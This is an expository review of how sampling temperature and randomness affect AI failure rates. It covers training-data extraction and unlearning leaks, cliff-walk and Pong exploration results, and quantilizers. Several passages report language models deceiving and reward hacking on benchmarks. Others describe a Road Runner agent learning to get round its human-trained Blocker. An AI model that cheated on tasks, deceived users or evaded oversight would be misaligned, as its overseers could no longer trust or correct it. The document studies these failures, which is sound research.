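A single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of the five responses generated at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Repeating a greedy (temperature 0) test will therefore usually give the same result, but it does not show how often the model complies at higher temperatures.

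### Memorised and unlearned text

Sampling can lower the average rate at which a model reproduces memorised text while putting more passages at risk of being reproduced. Researchers traditionally tested for memorisation by giving a model the start of a training passage and using greedy decoding to continue it. Some argued that random sampling favours new text and so makes exact copies less likely. Hayes and colleagues showed that the greedy test can miss memorised text. Greedy decoding failed to reproduce one passage because the model ranked one correct token second, but sampling reproduced that passage 16.2% of the time.

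They proposed a measure called (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A passage meets it if n independent draws have a probability of at least p of reproducing the passage at least once. Here p is a threshold that the tester chooses, while p(x) is still the probability of failure in one draw. The chance that all n draws miss is (1 − p(x))^n, so the condition is

1 − (1 − p(x))^n ≥ p, or n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p(x))

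For the passage with a p(x) of 16.2%, four draws are enough for a 50% chance of at least one copy, and 14 for a 90% chance. Testers can calculate p(x) without sampling by running the model once on the real passage and multiplying together the probabilities of each correct token.

Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 passages from the energy company Enron's emails, which were in the models' training data. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the passages with greedy decoding, and could reproduce 9.04% given enough draws when sampling from the 40 most probable tokens. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

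Researchers ran the same test on emails from outside the training data to check that the model was not reproducing passages by chance. With half a million draws, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of reproducing any given passage in 4.4% of the training set, compared with 0.3% of the unseen passages.

The same data suggest that a single sampled answer leaks less on average than a greedy one. Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 draws to match the greedy rate of 1.3% at a threshold of p = 0.5, and more than 169 at p = 0.999. By the formula above, both results mean that only about 1.3% of the passages had a p(x) of 4% or more. With fewer than ten draws and a high threshold, the extraction rate was close to zero, so very few passages can have had a p(x) much above 50%. These figures put the average p(x) at roughly 1% or less, below the greedy rate.

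Greedy testing can therefore overstate the leakage from a single query and understate how much of the training data is at risk over many queries. It can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but when Hayes and colleagues used sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of draws they compared.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extended the measure to models that do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, often several tokens at a time. Luo and colleagues proved that, if the blanks are filled in a fixed order, splitting the steps into smaller ones never makes an exact copy less likely. The proof assumes that seeing more correct tokens never makes the remaining ones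 harder to recover.

In one example, the model LLaDA-8B recovered an email address from its training data when it filled in the blanks over several steps, but not when it filled them all in a single step. The number of steps is another decoding setting that can change the failure rate. In a matched test, diffusion models leaked less personal information than left-to-right models.

#### Text that a model should have forgotten

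Machine unlearning tries to remove particular information from a trained model. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. When asked about the books, the model leaked none of the information in its greedy answers, but some of its sampled answers were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence limit on the chance of a leak was above 10%. The actual chance may be lower, because the limit allows for the uncertainty of estimating it from a limited number of answers.

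Sampling can make some answers leak more without raising the average leak. In another test, Scholten and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, to forget facts about invented authors, then scored how closely its answers matched the original ones. For two of the unlearning methods, sampled answers scored about the same on average as the greedy answer, but their scores varied considerably, and some answers revealed much more than the greedy one. This variation matters for passwords and other secrets, where a single complete leak can do more harm than many vague hints.

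Scholten and colleagues also reduced the risk by adding a training objective that concentrates probability on fewer tokens when a question concerns the forgotten material and preserves variety in other answers. Their system also switches to temperature 0 when the model's average confidence is high. As they strengthened the objective, the variation in answers about the forgotten material approached zero, and sampled answers leaked no more than greedy ones.

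### Where temperature made little difference

Some findings of little or no effect come from narrow tests. Bjarnason and colleagues found no significant difference for Devstral-2, but they compared only temperatures 0 and 0.2. With nano-agent, the averages differed by 0.3 points, with an uncertainty of slightly over one point in either direction because results varied between runs. This rules out a large effect between those two temperatures, but it does not show how the model would perform at temperature 1.

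Khalifa and colleagues tested a wider range of decoding settings on a second model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It cheated 60.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 60.0% at temperature 1. They think this suggests that its outputs were more spread out than those of the 7-billion-parameter model.

If the smaller model had one way to cheat and one way not to, and cheated with probability 0.6 on every puzzle, it would have cheated every time under greedy decoding. Nearly equal rates under greedy decoding and sampling are more likely if the model almost always cheats on about 60% of the puzzles and almost never on the rest. Increases on some puzzles may also have cancelled out decreases on others.

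Few experiments vary temperature while measuring deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) does so, and tests for deception on ordinary prompts that do not ask the model to lie. It scores each model separately on deceptive behaviour and deceptive intention. For the OpenAI models tested, both scores stayed largely the same from temperature 0 to 1. This stability does not extend to every model and kind of misconduct. In the insider-trading results of Libert and colleagues, two models changed greatly and others hardly at all.

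Researchers often report rates of deception and reward hacking only at temperature 0. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, uses temperature 0 for every model that allows the setting to be changed, and the provider's default for the rest. It reports average deception rates of 49.9% and 64.3% on its two types of task. The different settings make the models harder to compare, and the rates at temperature 0 may not match what users see at other temperatures.

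*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains coding models on answers sampled at temperature 1, but by default tests them with one greedy answer per task. In Countdown-Code, using greedy decoding instead of temperature 1 would have raised the measured cheating rate by 11 points for one model and by less than one point for the other.

### How training narrows the distribution

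Training can make a model less sensitive to temperature. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward and so lowers the probability of others. Researchers track this change with entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and about 0.69 nats when two options are equally probable.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token of an answer fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and that a model's answers became more alike. Researchers call a drop to very low entropy "entropy collapse". In *Internalize the Temperature* (2026), the average entropy per token of Qwen3-8B-Base fell below 0.08 nats. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 98.5% and 1.5% has about that entropy.

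Other kinds of training have a similar effect. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduces entropy much as lowering the temperature does, and that the reduction is greater in larger models. Song and colleagues found that training on human preferences reduced the variation between sampled runs on several tests.

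Temperature matters less when the distribution is narrow, because sampling is less likely to pick anything other than the most likely option. For a single choice, moving from greedy decoding to temperature 1 changes the failure probability by at most the total probability of the other options. If the safe option has probability 60% and the failure 40%, the failure probability is zero under greedy decoding, 36% at temperature 0.7 and 40% at temperature 1. If training has changed the probabilities to 99% and 1%, the failure probability is 0.14% at temperature 0.7 and 1% at temperature 1.

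If the failure has a 99% probability, the model fails almost every time at any of these temperatures. Narrowing the output distribution makes temperature matter less, but whether it makes failures rarer depends on which behaviour training has reinforced.

A low average entropy can also hide a few important choices. If one token in nine is an even choice between two options and the other eight are certain, the average is still below 0.08 nats. Small chances of departing from the greedy text add up in long outputs. If the most probable token has a probability of 98.5% at each step, a sampled text matches the greedy one for 100 tokens only 22% of the time. Many of the differences will be harmless rewordings, but some will lead an agent to take different actions.

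Temperature changed DeepSWE-preview's success rate by 11 to 15 points, even though its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning. With nano-agent at temperature 1, two runs on the same task typically diverged at about the fifth token. *Let it Calm* (2025) found that the average entropy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct decreases over the course of an answer, so most of the random variation enters early in that model too.

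How far a distribution narrows depends on the training method. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences: how tightly the algorithm limits each update, how much it reuses answers from earlier versions of the model, and how varied the training data are. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), correcting the numerical calculations alone turned an entropy collapse in Qwen3-8B into a rapid increase in entropy.

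Using a higher temperature during training does not reliably prevent a model from collapsing into very short answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a model trained with the entropy of its own tokens as the reward. The model collapsed at sampling temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

*Internalize the Temperature* restores some variety by "reheating" the model, or training it to imitate its own distribution at temperature 1.2. Further reinforcement learning then reached a higher reward than without this step. Two versions of the same model can therefore respond differently to the same temperature setting, so a developer who retrains a model would need to measure the effect again.

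## Exploration and random policies in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent usually needs some randomness during training, whereas a trained language model can run with or without sampling. The agent needs it because it can learn what an action does only by trying it. If it always took the action with the best results so far, it might never discover a better one. But an agent that tries everything also tries harmful actions, so exploration adds failures during training. Exploration also affects what the agent learns, and therefore how often it fails after training.

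### How agents explore

Many agents keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that will follow from each action in each state. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent picks one of its k actions uniformly at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Each other action therefore has a probability of ε/k.

Developers often start with a high ε and lower it during training. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the Atari game Space Invaders this way. The agent acted entirely at random for the first 25,000 steps. They then lowered ε steadily to 0.01 by step 1,250,000 and kept it there.

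Agents with a policy network explore by sampling actions from the network's probabilities. The network can learn to make a disastrous action very improbable, whereas epsilon-greedy exploration gives that action the same probability as one that is almost as good as the best. Training often includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, which stops the network from settling on one action too early.

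Some agents learn a deterministic policy directly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these agents usually explore by adding noise to the chosen action or by using a separate random policy to gather data.

### Walking along a cliff

The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) uses a grid of four rows and twelve columns to show how exploration affects what an agent learns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. If the agent moves onto the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. It loses one point for any other move. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it always moves in the direction it chooses, so exploration is the only source of randomness.

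The shortest path takes 13 moves: one up, eleven to the right along the edge, and one down. On eleven of its squares, a single wrong move leads over the cliff. That move is right from the start and down from each of the ten squares directly above the cliff. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent makes the wrong move with probability 0.1/4, or 2.5%, on each of these squares. The chance of getting past all eleven is 0.975^11, or about 76%, so the agent falls on about 24% of trips. This calculation ignores the detours that other random moves cause.

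Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, both with ε = 0.1. After each move, both methods adjust the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + highest Q-value in the next state

SARSA target = reward + Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes next

Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will act perfectly from the next state onwards. A square at the cliff's edge therefore keeps a high value, since a perfect agent never steps off. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the agent keeps falling because it does not act perfectly.

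The SARSA target includes the agent's own random moves. On each edge square, a 2.5% chance of losing 100 points costs 2.5 points on average, more than the move itself. SARSA therefore learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, where one random move is not enough to cause a fall. If that path follows the top row, the two compare as follows:

| | Edge path (Q-learning) | Top-row path (SARSA) |
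|---|---|---|
| Moves | 13 | 17 |
| Chance of a fall per trip, ε = 0.1 | about 24% | about 2.5% |
| Chance of a fall per trip, ε = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total reward per trip, ε = 0 | −13 | −17 |

Nearly all of the remaining risk on the top-row path comes from the start square.

If learning and exploration both stop, neither agent falls again. The Q-learning agent then has the better policy, because the SARSA agent still takes a detour to avoid falls that can no longer happen. If ε instead decreases gradually while learning continues, Sutton and Barto note that both methods end up with the shortest path. By a rough calculation, the edge path becomes better for SARSA once ε is below about 0.8%. Walking one row further from the cliff takes two extra moves, which lose two points, while walking along the ten edge squares loses about 10 × ε/4 × 100, or 250ε, points to falls.

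Q-learning fails here because it evaluates a different policy from the one the agent follows. If the randomness came from the environment instead, such as from slippery ground, the agent would sometimes fall even after its best moves, and Q-learning would learn to keep away from the edge too.

### Random actions and forgetting in Pong

In the cliff task, turning off exploration prevents every fall. But Saunders and colleagues found a case where choosing the most probable action made failures more common.

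"Trial without Error" (Saunders et al., 2017) aimed to train an agent without it ever causing a catastrophe. In the Atari game Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as the player's paddle getting close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game but simple to study. For about four hours, a person watched the agent, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent heavily for the attempt. The researchers then trained a second neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over.

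The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong, yet the agent went on attempting about one per hundred episodes. A comparison agent that received penalties but had no Blocker never stopped causing catastrophes either. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues turned two things on and off: random choice of actions and further learning. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets:

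| | Still learning | Learning stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled actions | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

After learning stopped, the catastrophic action kept a small probability, so sampling still selected it occasionally. The deterministic agent never attempted it, evidently because it was never the most probable action in the situations that came up.

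While the agent was still learning, each update changed the probabilities. Saunders and colleagues attribute the persistent attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it has learned as it trains on new experience. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. When there are several actions to choose from, an action with a 30% probability can be the most probable one. A sampling agent would then take it 30% of the time, and a deterministic agent would take it every time.

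Sampling may also have limited the forgetting. An agent that occasionally samples the catastrophic action gets a penalty, and the next update makes the action less probable. A deterministic agent gets no penalty until the action has become the most probable one. The experiment does not test either explanation for why the deterministic rate was more than six times the sampled one. The difference is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one type of agent in one game.

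Exploration can also uncover a failure that the agent then learns to repeat. In Road Runner, another Atari game, Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. An agent can earn extra points there by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of an easy level. Their first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote pursuing it. The Blocker failed to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

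After the researchers corrected labelling errors in the Blocker's training data, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. A failure probability measured early in training would not have shown the later increase, since the agent had not yet learned that the failure earned reward.

Such a Blocker also takes longer to train when failures are rare. In Pong, the person saw one catastrophe in every 166 observations and needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Each observation took 0.8 seconds. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one in every 100,000 observations, collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days.

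Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, restrict exploration by calculation instead of human judgement. For each state, they define a set of actions after which the agent can remain safe with certainty, and they design policies that choose only from that set. The simplest version draws actions until it gets a safe one. On the cliff grid, this would let the agent explore at any ε without falling. The method needs reliable limits on how the system can respond to each action, which are hard to obtain for a complicated environment.

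### When a deterministic policy is as safe as any

Under certain conditions, a designer who knows the environment well does not need randomness for safety. Gros and Zanon note that when an agent can observe the full state of its environment, at least one of the policies with the lowest expected cost is deterministic. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, prove the same for the policies with the highest probability of avoiding failure over a fixed number of steps, H.

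Their argument works backwards from the last step. Let V_k(x) be the lowest achievable probability of failure from state x when k steps have already passed. V is 1 in any unsafe state. After the last step, it is 0 in every safe state. For earlier steps, in a safe state,

V_k(x) = the minimum, over all actions, of the average of V_(k+1) over the possible next states

Choosing randomly between actions cannot make failure less likely than choosing the safest action. Suppose one action leads to failure 2% of the time and another 5% of the time, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Choosing between them with a coin flip leads to failure 3.5% of the time. The failure probability of any random choice is a weighted average of the actions' failure probabilities, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Taking the safest action at every step therefore gives a deterministic policy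 at least as safe as any random one.

The result assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the environment's random disturbances are independent from step to step. It also assumes that the probabilities of the next state vary smoothly with the state and action, and that the set of actions is closed and bounded, so that a best action exists. The policy may also need to depend on how many steps remain. For example, a robot with one step left can safely approach a hazard that it should avoid with a hundred steps left.

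The proof shows that a safest deterministic policy exists, but finding it requires a model of the environment. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that even with a model, the exact calculation is infeasible when states are continuous, and they study ways to approximate it. Always taking a trained network's most probable action also gives a deterministic policy, but usually not the safest one. The Pong agent could therefore do worse without sampling, even though some deterministic policy for Pong is as safe as any random one.

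### When a random policy does better

#### Limits on average cost

Developers often want an agent to do its job well while keeping the expected number of failures below a limit. The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) credits the framework to a 1999 work by Altman.

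Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 points and has a 2% chance of a collision, or a slow route, which earns 4 points and has no chance of one. Its average collision rate must not exceed 1%. A deterministic robot must always take the slow route, so it earns 4 points per trip. A robot that chooses its route by flipping a fair coin averages 7 points per trip and a 1% collision rate.

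Randomness makes this robot more useful and less safe, because it lets the robot take all the risk that the limit allows. With the same numbers but a different requirement, randomness can also make the robot safer. If the robot must earn at least 7 points per trip on average, a deterministic robot has to take the fast route every time and collides on 2% of trips. The coin-flipping robot meets the target with half as many collisions.

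The robot could get the same averages without randomness by alternating between the routes, if it could remember which one it took last. If it could travel at any speed, a medium speed might do as well as the coin flip or better. Randomness is strictly better only when these alternatives are unavailable or have worse trade-offs.

#### Hidden state without memory

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, argue that in many real decision problems an agent may be unable to tell two situations apart. For agents that do not try to infer the hidden state, they include stochastic policies in the search for a good policy. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, describe the goal of such a search as a policy that gives each observation its own probabilities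 over actions, chosen to maximise the average reward per step.

A two-state example shows why a random policy can help. A robot is equally likely to start in either of two rooms that look identical to it. One has an exit on the left and the other on the right. Moving the wrong way just bumps the robot into a wall. The robot has no memory, and it fails if it is still inside after ten moves.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to start in either of two rooms that look the same, and has ten tries to get out. The exit is on the left in the first room and on the right in the second. A deterministic robot makes the same move every time, because it always sees the same thing. If it always goes left, it leaves the first room at once but never leaves the second, so it fails half the time. A robot that chooses left or right with equal probability fails only if it picks the wrong direction ten times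 in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening, or about 0.1%.

This advantage depends on the robot getting another chance. If a wrong move sent it over a cliff, every policy, random or not, would fail half the time. Memory would also remove the need for randomness, since a robot that remembered going left could try going right next and would never fail. The proof by Laurenti and Lahijanian does not apply to the original robot, because the robot cannot see which room it is in.

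#### An opponent who adapts

The proof also assumes an environment that responds to the agent's actions, not to its policy. An intelligent opponent can study the policy and exploit any pattern. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors each night, and an intruder learns the guard's routine before choosing a door. A deterministic guard fails every time, because the intruder always picks the unwatched door. A guard who picks each door with equal probability fails only half the time, whatever the intruder does.

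The guard loses this advantage if the intruder can predict the draw or see it before choosing a door. If the intruder chose doors by a fixed rule, the guard could learn it and would not need randomness. Designers may also randomise because they distrust the agent's estimates of which actions are best, as with quantilizers.

### Training with randomness and deploying without it

The reasons to explore mostly disappear when training ends, so developers can train a random policy and deploy a deterministic one. Montenegro and colleagues note that real-world uses often require deterministic behaviour for reliability, safety and traceability. In practice, developers deploy both kinds of policy. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026), on large pre-trained models that control robots, allows either deterministic or sampled actions at deployment. *Soft Deterministic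 Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) describes a related approach, training a deterministic policy on data that a separate random policy gathers.

A deterministic policy may perform poorly if training includes too little exploration. *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (2025) compared stochastic and deterministic training for a simulated quadcopter. After 4 million steps, the stochastic agent had reached a maximum reward of about 2,750,000 and the deterministic agent about 175,000. Because this comparison is between training methods, it does not show how the stochastic agent would perform if it stopped sampling after training.

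#### How much the cost can change

Montenegro and colleagues calculate a limit on the effect of that last step. For a policy that adds random noise to each action, switching off the noise changes the expected total cost by at most

L × σ × √d

Here σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of quantities in an action, such as the forces at a robot's joints, and L measures how sharply the expected cost can change with the actions. For example, if the cost is the number of collisions per trip and L = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and d = 4, the limit is 0.1. If the noisy robot averages 0.15 collisions per trip, the deterministic one averages between 0.05 and 0.25.

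The limit applies in both directions, so switching off the noise could make the robot less safe. A developer could allow for this by training the robot to meet a stricter limit than the one it must meet in use. Montenegro and colleagues suggest a similar margin to cover the errors that remain after training.

Using less noise during training tightens the limit but also slows learning. In their analysis, the number of training samples needed grows with 1/σ², so halving the noise requires four times as many. They warn that the very low noise their theory recommends may be impractical. L can also grow with the length of the task, and it becomes very large where a small change in an action makes the difference between safety and disaster, so the limit may be too loose to be much use in those cases.

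#### Measured effects on trained game-playing agents

Agents that choose from a list of actions have no average action to fall back on, and developers usually make them deterministic by taking the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured what this does in eight video games that generate new levels automatically. Keshari trained six agents per game on 200 levels. He then tested each agent on 100 new levels, both with sampling and with the most probable action, and measured how well completely random play did on the same levels. The average scores for six of the games were:

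| Game | Sampled | Most probable action | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Coinrun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| Starpilot | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |
| Bossfight | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.09 |
| Fruitbot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

Sampling did better than taking the most probable action in Miner, Coinrun and Heist, but worse in Fruitbot and Bossfight. The difference in Starpilot was within the margin of error, which makes sense because its agents had the most concentrated probabilities.

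An agent scores 10 points in Heist for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so average scores translate directly into failure rates. The agents failed on about 71% of new levels when they sampled their actions and 95% when they always took the most probable action. Random play failed on about 68%, so always taking the most probable action was worse than acting at random, and the sampling agents had not learned anything that clearly helped them on new levels.

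Keshari suggests that the deterministic agents may keep repeating a failing sequence of moves that random play would eventually escape. The robot in the two-room example similarly bumps into the same wall forever.

Keshari also tested another explanation. The games offer 15 actions, but many of them have the same effect. Miner, for instance, has three ways to move left, which may divide the probability of moving left, just as different wordings divided the probability of a harmful answer in the seven-answer example. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions and then chose the most probable group. This changed the kind of action chosen on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the scores in both games stayed below those of random play. Divided probabilities are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although his grouping missed actions that are equivalent only in some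 situations.

These agents had little training by the standards of the field, and their probabilities were still widely spread, so better-trained agents might lose less when they stop sampling. But when Keshari trained the Heist agents for about three times as many steps, they still did worse than random play on new levels if they took the most probable action.

Keshari also inspected the code behind twelve earlier research projects that used these games. Eleven tested their agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled actions from the agents that had a policy network. In nine of them, the line of code that ran the test did not specify whether to sample. A developer who relied on such results but deployed the agent without sampling could see a very different failure rate.

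## Designs that choose at random to avoid a particular harmful action

A designer who knows which action is safest can program a system to take it, and choosing at random wouldn't make the system safer. Usually, though, the designer has only a score, such as points in a game or money earned, that roughly measures what people want. The action with the highest score may be harmful in a way the score doesn't measure, so some researchers have proposed systems that choose at random among actions with good scores.

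The boat-racing game Coastrunners is a well-known example of a flawed score. Carey (2019) describes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* how a reinforcement-learning agent maximised its points by driving in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost instead of finishing the race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) report in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. They suggest that an agent willing to give up about that much of its score could choose at random from a wide range of winning strategies.

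### Why a random choice might be safer

The argument assumes that harmful actions are rare among those the system considers, and that a system searching hard for the highest score may pick those actions because errors in the score make them look better than anything else. If both assumptions are true, a system that draws at random from a large set of acceptable actions is unlikely to take any particular harmful one.

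*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimises as hard as possible for a flawed measure might choose only from bad apples.

Choosing at random helps only if harmful actions are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful and the ranking is unrelated to harm. The top-ranked action and a random action from the top 100 then each have a 1% chance of being harmful. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that randomising would not help if errors in a reward signal were spread randomly across situations. They compare randomising to shuffling a list before running a sorting program that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling protects against an unlucky or malicious choice of list, but does not help if the list is already in random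 order.

Whether high scores point to errors depends on how large the errors can be. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the law depends critically on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal is very large (the tail of the gap's distribution).

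For example, suppose an action's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. An action with a score of 4 then has an expected true value of 2, so a higher score still indicates a better action. Now suppose instead that scores are exact, except that one action in 1,000 gets 20 extra points by mistake. Among many thousands of actions, the highest scorer is almost certainly one of those given extra points, and its true value is probably mediocre.

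An extreme score can also come with harm. *Another view of quantilizers*, a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a paperclip factory. A factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely high number is likely to be quite bad for the owner.

### Quantilizers

Taylor turned the argument into a precise design, the quantilizer, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It also needs a utility function, which scores the actions, and a number q between 0 and 1.

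The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until they hold a share q of the base probability. It then draws one of them in proportion to those probabilities. If the last action to qualify would take the total above q, only part of its probability counts. Here is an example with five actions:

| Action | Score | Base distribution | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
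|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| B | 90 | 4% | 8% | 40% | 0 |
| C | 80 | 15% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| D | 50 | 50% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.1, actions A and B together supply 5 percentage points of base probability and C supplies the other 5. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that picks the best action with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

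A quantilizer resembles top-p sampling, which also drops some options and scales up the probabilities of the rest. But it keeps the highest-scoring options, however improbable, instead of the most probable ones.

#### The limit on expected harm

Write D(a) for the base probability of action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action that qualifies in full has Q(a) = D(a)/q. The last action to qualify gets that much or less, and the remaining actions get zero. So for every action,

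Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful, because the inequality holds for every set of non-negative costs. If a failure has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0, the quantilizer's failure probability is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

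If a harmful action has a base probability of one in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. A maximiser that ranks the action first takes it every time.

No other method gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer with the same guarantee. If a system gave any action more than 1/q times its base probability, the guarantee would fail in the case where only that action caused harm. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit by giving the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

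A deterministic system has a much weaker guarantee because it gives one action a probability of 1. If that action's base probability is one in a million, the expected hidden cost can be a million times that of the base distribution. Carey points out that when the possible actions form a continuum, losses can be unlimited even for a system that picks the single best compromise between a high score and similarity to human demonstrations.

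#### Choosing q

A smaller q gives higher scores but a weaker guarantee, as the table shows for the one-in-a-million action. The table assumes that scores under the base distribution follow a bell curve, and it gives the average score in standard deviations above the base average.

| q | Highest possible probability of the harmful action | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 |
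| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 3.96 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 4.95 |

Each hundredfold increase in the permitted risk improves the score by less than the one before. *Embedded Agency* warns that performance seems to improve as developers keep adjusting q, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

An alternative is to draw 100 actions from the base distribution and take the one with the best score, which is equivalent to choosing among 100 seeds. The harmful action can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its probability is again at most about 1 in 10,000. If scores follow a bell curve, the chosen action's score averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, slightly below the quantilizer's 2.67.

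### Tests in small environments

Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Their version of a quantilizer explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random a state whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there.

They prove a guarantee for environments with many high-reward states. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, they set the threshold at about 0.968. By assumption, at least 3.2% of states are above it. Even if these include every false state, an agent choosing among them at random picks a false one at most 3.2% of the time. Its true reward therefore averages at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. Under the same conditions, an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may get almost no true reward.

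They also tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. One, two or four goal squares were worth 0.9 each, and empty squares were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, which explored at random 10% of the time, and with an agent that applied the softmax to its Q-values. After a million steps, the average true rewards over 100 runs were:

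| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

All three thresholds allow only the goal squares and the false one. An agent that chose among these squares with equal probability would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results are close to these averages for two and four goals but well below the average for one, and the design does not explain that shortfall. Even with four goals, a quantilizer should settle on the false square in about one run in five.

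All the agents in the table used randomness, but only the quantilizer benefited much. Everitt and colleagues explain why with an example in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a single state with a false reward. With 100 actions, an agent that chooses an action at random ends up in the state with the false reward 99% of the time, whereas a quantilizer that chooses at random between the two states ends up there only half the time. Choosing at random among policies has the same problem as choosing among actions, because many policies may get their reward from the same state with a false reward.

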